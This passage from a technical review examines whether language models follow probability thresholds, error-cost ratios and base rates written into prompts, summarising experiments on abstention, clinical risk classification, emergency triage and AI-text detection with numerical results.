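
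Moon gives three conditions for a model to follow a stated threshold t. The model must have the option of declining to answer, it must have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it must compare that estimate with t, so that raising t never makes it answer more often. A high abstention rate is evidence only for the first condition.

### Naming the reply mattered more than the number

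Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompt contained a short factual question, then the rule (for example, "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%") and the number of points for abstaining. A second format added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The models always chose the most likely next word, so their decisions involved no randomness.

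The table gives the share of 500 questions that the models declined. Moon ran eight other models, six of which appear in the lower rows.

| Model | Rule only: t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With the added line: t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
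| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 67% | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 36% | 37% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 54% | 59% | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 32% | 29% | 50% | 49% | 50% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The line also raised abstention, from 4% to 54%, when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

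Qwen3-14B, Phi-4, Mistral-7B and Granite-3.3-8B declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line in place, and none of their rates rose by more than 3.4 points. A lack of room to decline more doesn't explain these small increases, as it might for a model already declining 93% of questions.

The 12 checkpoints may instead have assigned nearly all their answers a less than even chance of being right, in which case declining them at every threshold would be correct. Moon grants that the flat rates are consistent with this. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 97% of the questions at t = 0.5, and when the prompt forced it to answer those questions, only about a third of its answers were right. But when Moon prompted the same model to estimate how likely its forced answers were to be right, it gave 90% or more for 93% of them, so any low estimates it had were not reflected in its stated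 confidence.

Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold's value did. With t fixed at 0.75 and no line naming "I abstain", the average abstention rate was 24% when the rule described point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. It was 9% when the prompt also asked for a short reply. The rate was 55% with a line that permitted "I don't know" but gave no threshold.

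Two other studies had similar results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. If a right answer earns one point, those penalties call for thresholds from 9% to 99%. Abstention on a set of very hard questions stayed largely the same, and so did the models' stated confidence. At high penalties, the models lost many points they would have kept if code had applied the threshold to their stated confidence afterwards. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that abstention responded far more to a reward for declining than to the penalty for errors. That seems to conflict with Moon's results, since t is the reward for declining in the version of the rule Moon used. Moon's explanation is that models respond to whether the prompt rewards declining, but hardly to the size of the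 reward.

### Questions declined at 50% and answered at 90%

A classifier that applies an external threshold to a fixed score can't decline a question at t = 0.5 and then answer it at t = 0.9. Moon tested whether instructed models do this by asking each of 1,000 questions at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, with only the rule in the prompt. On average, a checkpoint declined 13.5% of the questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one. The share was 30% to 40% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints, about 8% for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, and 1% to 3% for OLMo 2.

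The low reversal rate for OLMo 2 is not evidence that it followed the thresholds. It declined only about 5% of the questions at t = 0.75, so there were few chances for a reversal. Chances were also limited in the format that named "I abstain", where reversals affected 0.2% to 7.6% of the questions, because the models nearly always declined and Moon tested only three thresholds.

The result is solid for OLMo 3 but weaker for the other families, because it depends on what counts as declining. Another language model graded the replies, and nearly all the abstentions it counted for OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 did not openly decline in the first sentence. When Moon counted only replies that did, the share of reversals rose to between 32% and 54% for OLMo 3 and fell to 2.3% or less for the other families.

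Many of OLMo 3's decisions also seem to have been close to a toss-up. When Moon used random sampling to run the final version five times on each of 100 questions, all five decisions agreed on only 45 of them. A small change in the prompt, such as a different number, could therefore tip a decision either way. Moon also points out that mentioning a threshold might change the model's estimate of its own answer. The model could then be applying each threshold correctly, but to a different estimate each time. An operator would still get decisions that don't follow the order of the thresholds.

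### When the prompt supplies the probability

The models may be able to apply a threshold but lack a usable estimate of their own correctness to compare with it. Moon tested this on 50 questions by giving them the estimate. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a statement that this answer had a c% probability of being correct (with c between 20 and 95), and the rule. The model only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining.

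A model that follows the rule switches from abstaining to answering where c equals t. For each checkpoint, Moon estimated the value of c at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. In the final version of OLMo 3, this effective threshold was 0.55 when the prompt set t to 0.5, 0.64 when it set t to 0.75, and 0.68 when it set t to 0.9. Raising t by 0.40 therefore raised the effective threshold by 0.13. In SmolLM3's final version, the effective threshold rose from 0.40 to 0.62. Tulu 3's fell from 0.11 to 0.05, so the model became slightly more likely to answer as the rule became stricter. OLMo 2's behavior hardly depended on c.

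Moon also measured responsiveness on a scale where ignoring t scores 0 and following the rule exactly scores 1. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The scale heavily penalizes gradual changes in a model's answers, but even a model with perfectly placed thresholds and a gentle slope would score 0.22, far above the checkpoints' average.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own prediction about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, so they may have been applying the threshold to a mixture of the two. This makes their results harder to interpret. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability and still followed the threshold poorly.

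The models did better when Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers. The average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Some of these models can therefore compare two percentages to some degree, but they mostly fail when the prompt also includes a real question.

Larger models were more responsive with the question present. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, Phi-4 0.31 and OLMo 2 32B 0.25, although Moon tested the first two on only 20 questions. This responsiveness hardly carried over to the models' decisions about their own answers, where the prompt didn't include the probability. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Phi-4.

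A good score doesn't show that a model follows the threshold either. With the rule alone at t = 0.75, OLMo 2 32B earned 0.33 points per question, while all 12 smaller checkpoints scored below 0, the score for declining everything. Yet the 32B model declined 40% of the questions at t = 0.5 and 37% at t = 0.9. Its answers were accurate enough to earn points at t = 0.75, but the threshold had little effect on which questions it answered.

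### The same threshold applied outside the model

Moon then used code, rather than the models, to decide which answers to release. Each checkpoint had to answer every question, then judge its answer "true" or "false" in a fresh conversation. The token probabilities of those two options gave a score. Isotonic regression, fitted to labelled answers to other questions in the same set, converted the score into a probability. The code released the answer only if this probability was above t.

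The table compares this with the prompt that named "I abstain", using averages over the 12 checkpoints. The last three columns give points per question minus t, on the scale where declining a question earns t, so a model that declines everything gets 0.

| t | Answered, prompt | Answered, external | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, external | Gain, prompt | Gain, external | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
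| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold was clearly better for all 12 checkpoints. The difference at 0.75 could be due to chance, and at 0.9 both methods scored within 0.01 points of what declining everything would score.

The external threshold's advantage at 0.5 probably came from the larger number of questions answered rather than from better selection. When Moon used the score to select as many questions as the prompted models had answered, the two selections did not clearly differ in accuracy. The prompted models had made a reasonable selection of 7% to 9% of the questions, but Moon had no way to raise that share to 46% through the prompt. The external threshold made that possible, but its selection was still far from perfect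 because the score separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

The external threshold also needed labels from the same kind of questions it was used on. Half of the questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and half from PopQA, which asks about entities ranging from famous to obscure. When Moon fitted the probabilities on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA at t = 0.75, the threshold released 29% of the answers and scored 0.066 points lower than declining everything would have. This implies that only about 52% of the released answers were right. The prompt that named "I abstain" scored 0.071 points higher than the threshold because it still declined nearly everything. When Moon fitted the probabilities on PopQA and used them on TriviaQA, the threshold was too strict but still beat the prompt at t = 0.5.

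Labels from the new dataset would have fixed the cut-off. For the final version of OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, 200 labels were enough to do better than declining everything, but 100 were not. Without recalibration, the threshold did very badly on the raw scores.

### Training the response to the number

A model might learn to follow the number if its training included examples of doing so. Moon tried this on the final version of OLMo 3 7B, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training replies answered a question only when its recalibrated score was above the threshold in the prompt. One version was trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and another on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the share of 1,000 test questions that each version answered, alongside the results for the external threshold that the training was meant to imitate.

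| Threshold in the prompt | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

The version trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, when it should have answered more. The version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions at each higher threshold, including thresholds it hadn't seen in training, and it declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one on only 0.1% of questions. It failed a stricter test that Moon had fixed in advance, because at unseen thresholds its decisions matched the external rule for a neighboring threshold at least as well as the rule for the requested one. It was also trained on 50% more examples than the two-threshold version, so the additional thresholds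 may not explain all of the improvement.

Neither version was robust to changes in the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." at t = 0.75 raised the share of questions answered to about 93% for both. The same sentence had raised the untrained model's share from 38% to 97%.

Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to state better confidences, so that code could apply the threshold to them. In two of three runs, the model learned to write 29% for nearly every answer. Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Training that model's decision at two thresholds raised its score at 0.75, a threshold not used in training, from −0.05 to 0.09 points per question, though Moon ran this only once. So the failures on OLMo 3 don't show that training can't work. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes another way to teach models to adapt to a requested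 threshold.

### Larger models and a step-by-step instruction

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favor of instructions. The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), Qwen3-Next (80 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion) on 1,000 factual questions with four answer options each. In the prompt, they told the model to choose an answer and silently rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100. If the rating was above T%, the model was to write the number of its answer. If it was below, the model was to write "5" to consult an oracle. They ran every question at each T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

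Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models. It also depended on the model's confidence in its answer, which the researchers had measured from token probabilities in an earlier run without the option to abstain. For GPT-4o, confidence and the requested threshold had about equally strong effects. Question difficulty, question wording and the availability of relevant Wikipedia text mattered much less. This is what one would expect if the model compares its confidence with the requested threshold.

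The comparison was far from exact. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's decisions and worked out the requested threshold at which it would abstain half the time:

T₅₀ = shift + scale × confidence + a term for question difficulty

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so an answer with 80% confidence would reach its tipping point at T = 80. The model would also switch abruptly from answering to abstaining at that point. The last column below, calculated from the fitted curves, shows how much T would have to increase to raise the abstention rate for a given answer from 20% to 80%.

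| Model | Scale | Shift | Tipping point at 80% confidence | Increase in T from 20% to 80% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46 | 86 points |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67 | 81 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76 | 109 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54 | 46 points |
| Perfect compliance | 1 | 0 | 80 | 0 points |

GPT-4o was much too cautious. According to its fitted curve, it would decline most answers in which it had 50% confidence even at T = 0, when it should answer everything. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions at T = 10. A random guess among the four options is right 25% of the time, so there was no reason to abstain at that threshold. Each 10-point increase in T made GPT-4o's remaining answers only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

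DeepSeek looks nearly perfect in the first three columns, and Kumaran and colleagues describe it as essentially well calibrated, but their tipping points leave out the difficulty term. With that term set to a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's tipping point at 80% confidence moves from 76 to about 96, and Gemma's from 54 to about 62. DeepSeek's response was also so gradual that raising the threshold from 0 to 100 wouldn't take its abstention rate from 20% to 80% on a given question.

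Some of this imprecision may come from the measurement. The researchers' estimate of confidence may differ from the one the model uses, and noise in that estimate makes a sharp threshold look gradual. But an operator doesn't have the model's estimate either, and can judge the instruction only by the resulting decisions.

Gemma's results also call for caution because they depend on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for the other three models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until T reached 80, and on only about a third above that. The fitted effect of the threshold was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. Thirteen produced more than 80% abstention at T = 100, and the researchers used the one that produced 100%. They selected it only for its behavior at T = 100, so the orderly rise in abstention at lower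 thresholds is a real finding. But Gemma's figures in the table come from one chosen wording, and the original prompt, which meant the same, would have led to the opposite conclusion. The researchers also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of the questions in an earlier experiment, so the sample favors models that abstain more readily.

### Why the two studies disagree

Moon found almost no response to the number, and Kumaran and colleagues found a strong one. The range of thresholds could explain part of the difference, because a model can obey T = 0 ("always answer") and T = 100 ("always abstain") without estimating anything. But it is unlikely to explain all of it. On GPT-4o's fitted curve, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 would increase the abstention rate for a question from 50% to 79%. Over the same range, Moon's 12 checkpoints changed by less than a point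 when the prompt named the reply.

Model size seems unlikely to explain why Gemma 3 27B could respond when Moon's models did not. Moon's main models were smaller, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, but Moon's two 32-billion-parameter models are slightly larger than Gemma and were just as unresponsive. Gemma also went from no response to a strong one without any change in size.

I therefore suspect that the format of the task matters more. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to choose, rate, compare and then write one digit. Abstaining was a fifth option, which the model could select as easily as any answer. Moon gave the model the condition but not the steps, and the model had to reply in its own words. Moon also cites a 2025 experiment by Wu, Tam and colleagues in which frontier models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working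 out the expected score. No experiment has changed size, format and task one at a time, so this remains a guess.

Written reasoning might help by giving the model room to carry out the comparison, but the little evidence available comes from small models. When Moon ran OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning version of OLMo 3, on 100 questions, the abstention rate rose from 35% at t = 0.75 to 38% at t = 0.9. However, Moon counted replies that ran out of space before finishing as abstentions, and their share rose from 17% to 22%, so the model may not have responded to the threshold at all. A second reasoning model declined slightly fewer questions at the higher threshold.

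Kalai and colleagues tested the four most capable models in any of these experiments, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. Those four did respond to the number in the prompt, which suggests that the flat rates in Moon's study reflect a weakness of smaller models or of the format, not of language models in general. Their accuracy didn't match the requested level, but a better-calibrated successor could come much closer with the same prompt.

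An operator can partly test whether any model treats the number in the prompt as a threshold, without labelled data, by running the same few hundred messages at two settings, such as 50% and 90%. If the model flags about as many messages at both settings, or flags many at 90% that it didn't flag at 50%, it isn't using the number as a threshold. If it flags fewer at 90%, and nearly all of those were also flagged at 50%, the operator still needs labelled messages to measure the error rates that "90%" produces.

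## Error costs and base rates written into the prompt

An operator who writes "flag only if you are 90% certain" has to choose the cut-off first. The operator can instead give the model facts that determine the cut-off, such as "missing a threat is 20 times as bad as a false alarm" or "about 1% of these messages are unsafe", and leave the model to work it out. This is often easier for the operator. A hospital, for example, may have a clear view of how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to admit a healthy patient without having any view about probability thresholds. But the model then has more steps to get right.

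### How far the cut-off should move

The cost-optimal rule is to flag a message when its probability of being unsafe reaches p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, p* is 1/3, and if it costs 20 times as much, p* is 1/21. In log-odds the rule becomes

ln[p* / (1 − p*)] = −ln(C_FN / C_FP),

so the cut-off falls from −0.7 to −3.0. The difference of 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, and any tenfold increase in the cost of a miss should lower the cut-off by that amount. A tenfold increase in the cost of a false alarm should raise it by 2.3.

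A base rate changes the probability that a message is unsafe, not the cut-off for flagging it. When the share of unsafe messages falls from 50% to 1%, the log-odds that any given message is unsafe fall by 4.6 (ln 99). Error costs move the cut-off on the same log-odds scale, so the two effects can cancel out. If misses cost 99 times as much as false alarms and 1% of messages are unsafe, the classifier should flag the same messages as it would with equal costs and an even split.

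For the classifier with d′ = 2, a shift of 2.3 in log-odds moves the criterion c by 2.3/2, or 1.15:

| Share of unsafe messages | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | c | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −0.35 | 91% | 26% |
| 50% | 20 | −1.50 | 99% | 69% |
| 1% | 2 | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.80 | 58% | 3.6% |

The same sentence about costs implies an FPR of 69% on one stream and 3.6% on the other. An operator who needs a particular FPR can't find the cost ratio that produces it without knowing both the base rate and d′.

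### Decisions that contradict the model's own estimate

To follow a cost instruction, a model has to estimate a probability, keep that estimate when it sees the costs, and choose the action that the estimate and costs imply. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested these steps separately on six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short case descriptions, such as one of a student who might drop out, and asked for a probability from the description alone. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same description with the costs of both errors and asked for a probability and a decision. The prompts expressed the costs in eight forms, including insurance premiums and bets, but never stated the thresholds that the costs implied, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.91.

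When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response; a coin toss would contradict it half the time. The larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones. The probabilities also changed when the prompt included the costs, by 0.16 to 0.24 on average beyond what random sampling explains. That is enough to reverse many decisions. For example, if missing a dropout costs ten times as much as unnecessary support, the threshold for offering support is 0.09, so a student whose estimated probability of dropping out falls from 0.25 to 0.08 no longer gets help.

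Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% in three of the larger models, but the probabilities still moved. The models were also bad at noticing when a cost was missing. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, for example about how long the support takes, and asked the models to identify what was missing. Answering directly, they classified only 11% to 43% of the cases correctly. An operator who states how bad a miss is and forgets to compare it with a false alarm will probably get a confident verdict anyway. (All these figures are for the models before the fine-tuning that the paper goes on to test.)

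### Eleven cost ratios for 768 patients

The most detailed test of cost instructions on a classifier comes from medicine. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset of 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years. They turned each record into a short description of eight facts, including age, blood glucose and body mass index. They then asked four open-weight models (Qwen-2.5 7B and 32B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B) to label the patient's risk HIGH or LOW. The models answered in one word, without reasoning, and the researchers calculated the log-odds of HIGH against LOW from the token probabilities.

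One sentence in the prompt stated the relative costs of a miss and a false alarm. It described them as equally costly, or either one as 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 times as costly as the other. The original wording compared the cost of a false negative with that of a false positive and explained both terms. Variant A dropped the technical terms and compared missing one patient with flagging another. Variant B read "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert."

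The researchers then applied two tests. The mirror test compares a cost of 20 with a cost of 2, once for misses and once for false alarms. A higher cost for misses should push the log-odds toward HIGH, and a higher cost for false alarms should push them toward LOW. A model that reacts to the larger number but ignores which error it applies to shifts the log-odds in the same direction both times and fails. A combination of model and sentence passes if the log-odds for most patients move in the right direction in both comparisons.

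The coherence test uses all five ratios on each side. For each patient, it measures whether the log-odds rise as the penalty for misses grows and, separately, whether they rise as the penalty for false alarms shrinks. The measure is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when the order is perfect and −1 when it is fully reversed. The researchers kept the two sides apart because a single correlation over all ten ratios could be high even if the model responded only to which error was worse, not to the size of the ratio.

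| Model | Sentence | Shift when a miss costs 20, not 2 (should be +) | Shift when a false alarm costs 20, not 2 (should be −) | Patients with τ above 0 on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Original | +0.713 | −0.244 | 77.7% |
| Llama 70B | Variant A | +0.182 | +0.036 | 17.1% |
| Llama 70B | Variant B | −0.142 | −0.217 | 37.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Original | +0.459 | −0.672 | 84.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Variant A | +0.151 | +0.256 | 9.8% |
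| Qwen 32B | Variant B | −1.450 | +0.083 | 0.1% |
| Llama 8B | Original | +0.074 | +0.115 | 1.2% |
| Llama 8B | Variant A | +0.328 | +0.218 | 5.2% |
| Llama 8B | Variant B | +0.138 | +0.115 | 1.8% |
| Qwen 7B | Original | +0.268 | +0.272 | 6.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Variant A | +0.115 | +0.043 | 30.7% |
| Qwen 7B | Variant B | −0.415 | −0.514 | 5.6% |

Of the 12 combinations, only the two larger models with the original sentence passed both tests. Both models failed with either paraphrase. In nine of the ten failures, the log-odds moved the same way whichever error became costlier. Qwen 7B is the clearest case, with shifts of +0.268 and +0.272. In the remaining failure, Qwen 32B with Variant B, the model became much less likely to write HIGH when misses became costlier, when it should have become more likely to. This was the largest shift in the table.

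Whether Llama 70B passes depends somewhat on which costs are compared. When Liu and colleagues used 10 instead of 20 as the higher cost, the model's average shifts had the right signs with all three sentences. With Variant B, raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 10 increased the log-odds by 0.087, but raising it further to 20 reduced them by 0.229. Qwen 32B passed with the original sentence, but its average shift also fell, from +0.634 at a cost of 10 to +0.459 at a cost of 20. Doubling the cost of a miss from 10 to 20 would therefore have made the model slightly less likely to flag.

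### Why 0.7 is not a third of 2.3

Llama 70B's shift of +0.713 is not necessarily too small, even though it is about a third of the ideal 2.3 for a tenfold change in cost. The ideal applies to the model's log-odds that the patient will develop diabetes, whereas the measured shift is in the log-odds of the word HIGH, and the two can differ. For example, a model can write HIGH with near certainty for a patient to whom it would give a 60% chance of diabetes. If the log-odds of HIGH vary more widely than the log-odds of diabetes, even a shift of 2.3 could be too small, and if they vary less, 0.713 could be enough.

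Comparisons within one model are safer but can still mislead. Costlier misses and costlier false alarms should produce shifts of equal size, but Llama 70B's shift was about three times as large for misses as for false alarms, while Qwen 32B's was larger for false alarms. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the size of the shift was proportional to the costs.

Some prompts also added a hint to the cost sentence, telling the model to err toward HIGH or toward LOW when uncertain. This hint gives the model the conclusion it was supposed to draw from the costs. The operating points were more spread out than with costs alone, but they still didn't clearly separate a cost ratio of 2 from a ratio of 20.

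### Information that is present but not used

The models may have failed because their internal activity didn't encode the patient's risk or the cost sentence. To check, Liu and colleagues fitted probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activity. They averaged the activity for each of two groups of prompts, drew a line between the averages, and classified new patients by their position along that line.

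The probes predicted which patients developed diabetes with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional statistical classifiers on the same data. They also detected whether the prompt made misses or false alarms the worse error, with an AUROC of 1.00 in the early layers. In Llama 70B, this second AUROC stayed at 1.00 for the first 30 of 80 layers, then fell by nearly 20% at about the depth where the patient's risk and the model's own decision became decodable.

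This doesn't show that the model used the costs. The researchers fit the probe with labels that the model isn't given, and the probe will pick up any trace of the information, even one that no later layer uses. The prompt also states the cost ratio, but that isn't evidence that the model acts on it. The perfect score in the early layers may reflect little more than a difference in word order between the two kinds of prompt. Demonstrating use requires changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its verdict changes, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

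The researchers also found that in the larger models, the patients for whom the model's internal activity changed most when the costs flipped from 20:1 to 1:20 tended to have the largest changes in log-odds, with correlations of up to 0.73 in Qwen 32B and 0.66 in Llama 70B. In the smaller models the correlations were negative. The researchers then applied the mirror test to the internal activity. In Llama 70B, raising the miss cost and raising the false-alarm cost moved the activity mostly in the same direction, and 68% to 94% of the response was common to both. The model therefore seems to have encoded that a number was large separately from which error was worse, without properly combining the two.

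Laubrock found a similar gap in the models that judged whether a human or an AI had written German texts. On newspaper articles, probes separated the two kinds of text with a median d′ of 2.66. The models' own answers had a d′ between −1.30 and +0.60; a negative value means the models ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

### Stating the share of positive cases

The same study contains the most careful test of stated base rates. Laubrock told six open models, before and after post-training, that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated rate from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds that each text is AI-written. The table gives the average shift and the average change in the criterion c.

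| Model | Shift in log-odds, base | Shift in log-odds, post-trained | Change in c, base | Change in c, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 | 0.42 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 | 1.67 | 2.93 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 | 1.73 | 0.07 |
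| Ideal | 2.77 | 2.77 | | |

All the base models shifted too little, and five of the six post-trained models shifted too far, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9. The size of the shift also depended on the wording. The first version of the sentence gave the AI share before the human share. Laubrock reversed the order for three of the model families, keeping the information the same. The shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in post-trained Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 in OLMo 2, but rose slightly in post-trained OLMo 3 Think, from 1.21 to 1.48.

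The last two columns show why an operator shouldn't judge a control by the shift in log-odds alone. The log-odds of the base version of Gemma 3 12B moved by only 0.50, yet its criterion changed by 1.67, because base models give most texts very similar scores and a small shift carries many of them across the cut-off. Post-trained Qwen3's log-odds moved by 3.67, but its criterion barely changed because it gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Relative to the spread of each model's scores, the base models were already quite responsive and the post-trained ones somewhat more so. The labels "too little" and "too much" are accurate only if the log-odds reflect the model's real probabilities, and Laubrock treats 2.77 as a point of reference, not a standard the models had to meet.

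Stating a higher share of AI texts in the prompt moved the criterion toward answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and never moved it the other way. In the other 24, the model gave almost all texts the same answer, so the criterion couldn't move.

A safety filter would need a far more extreme statement than any of these. Going from an even split to 1% requires a shift of 4.6. With equal costs, the classifier with d′ = 2 should then flag about 10% of the unsafe messages, and if it moved twice as far as it should, it would flag almost none. Even with a more capable model, an operator couldn't tell how large a correction the stated base rate should produce. Elkan's correction replaces an old base rate with a new one. An operator who recalibrates outside the model knows the old rate, because it is the share of positives in the labelled data, but nobody knows what rate is implicit in a language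 model's classifications before the prompt mentions one.

### The operating point with no costs stated

A model that receives no information about costs still makes both kinds of error at some rate, and so behaves as if it had been given some. These are the rates that Liu and colleagues measured without a cost sentence, with the d′ and c they imply:

| Model | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
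| Qwen 7B | 98% | 72% | 1.5 | −1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 62% | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama 70B | 93% | 53% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama 8B | 88% | 51% | 1.1 | −0.6 |

All four models lean heavily toward HIGH, and they differ more in criterion (c) than in sensitivity (d′). Their verdicts discriminate about as well as the probes, whose AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to a d′ of 1.35. The verdicts therefore reflect the risk information the models encode, but nobody chose the cut-offs.

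Even a statement that the two errors cost the same moved every model from these defaults toward LOW, by a median of 0.25 to 0.375 in three of them and 1.125 in Llama 70B. For Llama 70B, that is more than the average effect of a tenfold increase in the cost of a miss. The models may have been weighting misses more heavily by default, and the statement may have corrected this. But it was also the first mention of false positives in the prompt, and that mention alone may have moved the models toward LOW.

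One model can look better than another only because of where its default cut-off lies. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate online content, adds up the costs of misses and false alarms and finds that the model with the lowest total changes with the share of harmful content and the relative cost of a miss. The same is true of the diabetes figures. If half the patients develop diabetes, Llama 70B has a lower total error cost than Qwen 7B until a miss counts 3.8 times as much as a false alarm. That threshold rises to 34 times if one in ten patients develops diabetes.

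Current commercial models have default cut-offs too. In a published test, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, sent only 48% of emergency cases to an emergency department, along with about 10% of the other cases. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same cases without stating any priorities. These models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and wrongly flagged 12% to 28% of the other cases. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the cut-off, because all the models ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 or higher.

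The cut-off can't be the whole explanation. On an equal-variance curve with an AUROC of 0.95, an FPR of 10% goes with a recall of about 85%, far above 48%. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT Health fell below the curve of GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on, and its system prompt and safeguards are unknown. The recall figures are also unreliable, because the 64 emergencies in this comparison seem to be 16 versions each of only four cases, varying details such as the patient's race and sex.

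Measuring a model's priorities is more reliable than asking the model about them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the decisions and stated probabilities of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout to infer the cost ratio behind each model's diagnoses. When asked what ratio they had used, all three models struggled to describe the one that explained their decisions.

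### Stated costs in emergency triage

The triage study is also the best evidence that cost instructions can work. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, each at three levels of reasoning, on 1,248 case descriptions. They asked for the probability of an emergency in one conversation and a yes-or-no decision in another. The decision prompt listed the cost of each error next to the decision that would cause it and told the model to minimize the expected cost. The cost ratios ranged from 100:1 to 1:100. The researchers used the probabilities and decisions to work out the ratio each model had in effect applied.

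The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratio closely over most of the range when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off stayed within a narrow band whatever the requested ratio. Both Claude models always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Giving the threshold directly, such as 0.09 for a ratio of 10:1, produced similar results, so calculating p* from the costs doesn't seem to be the main difficulty for these models.

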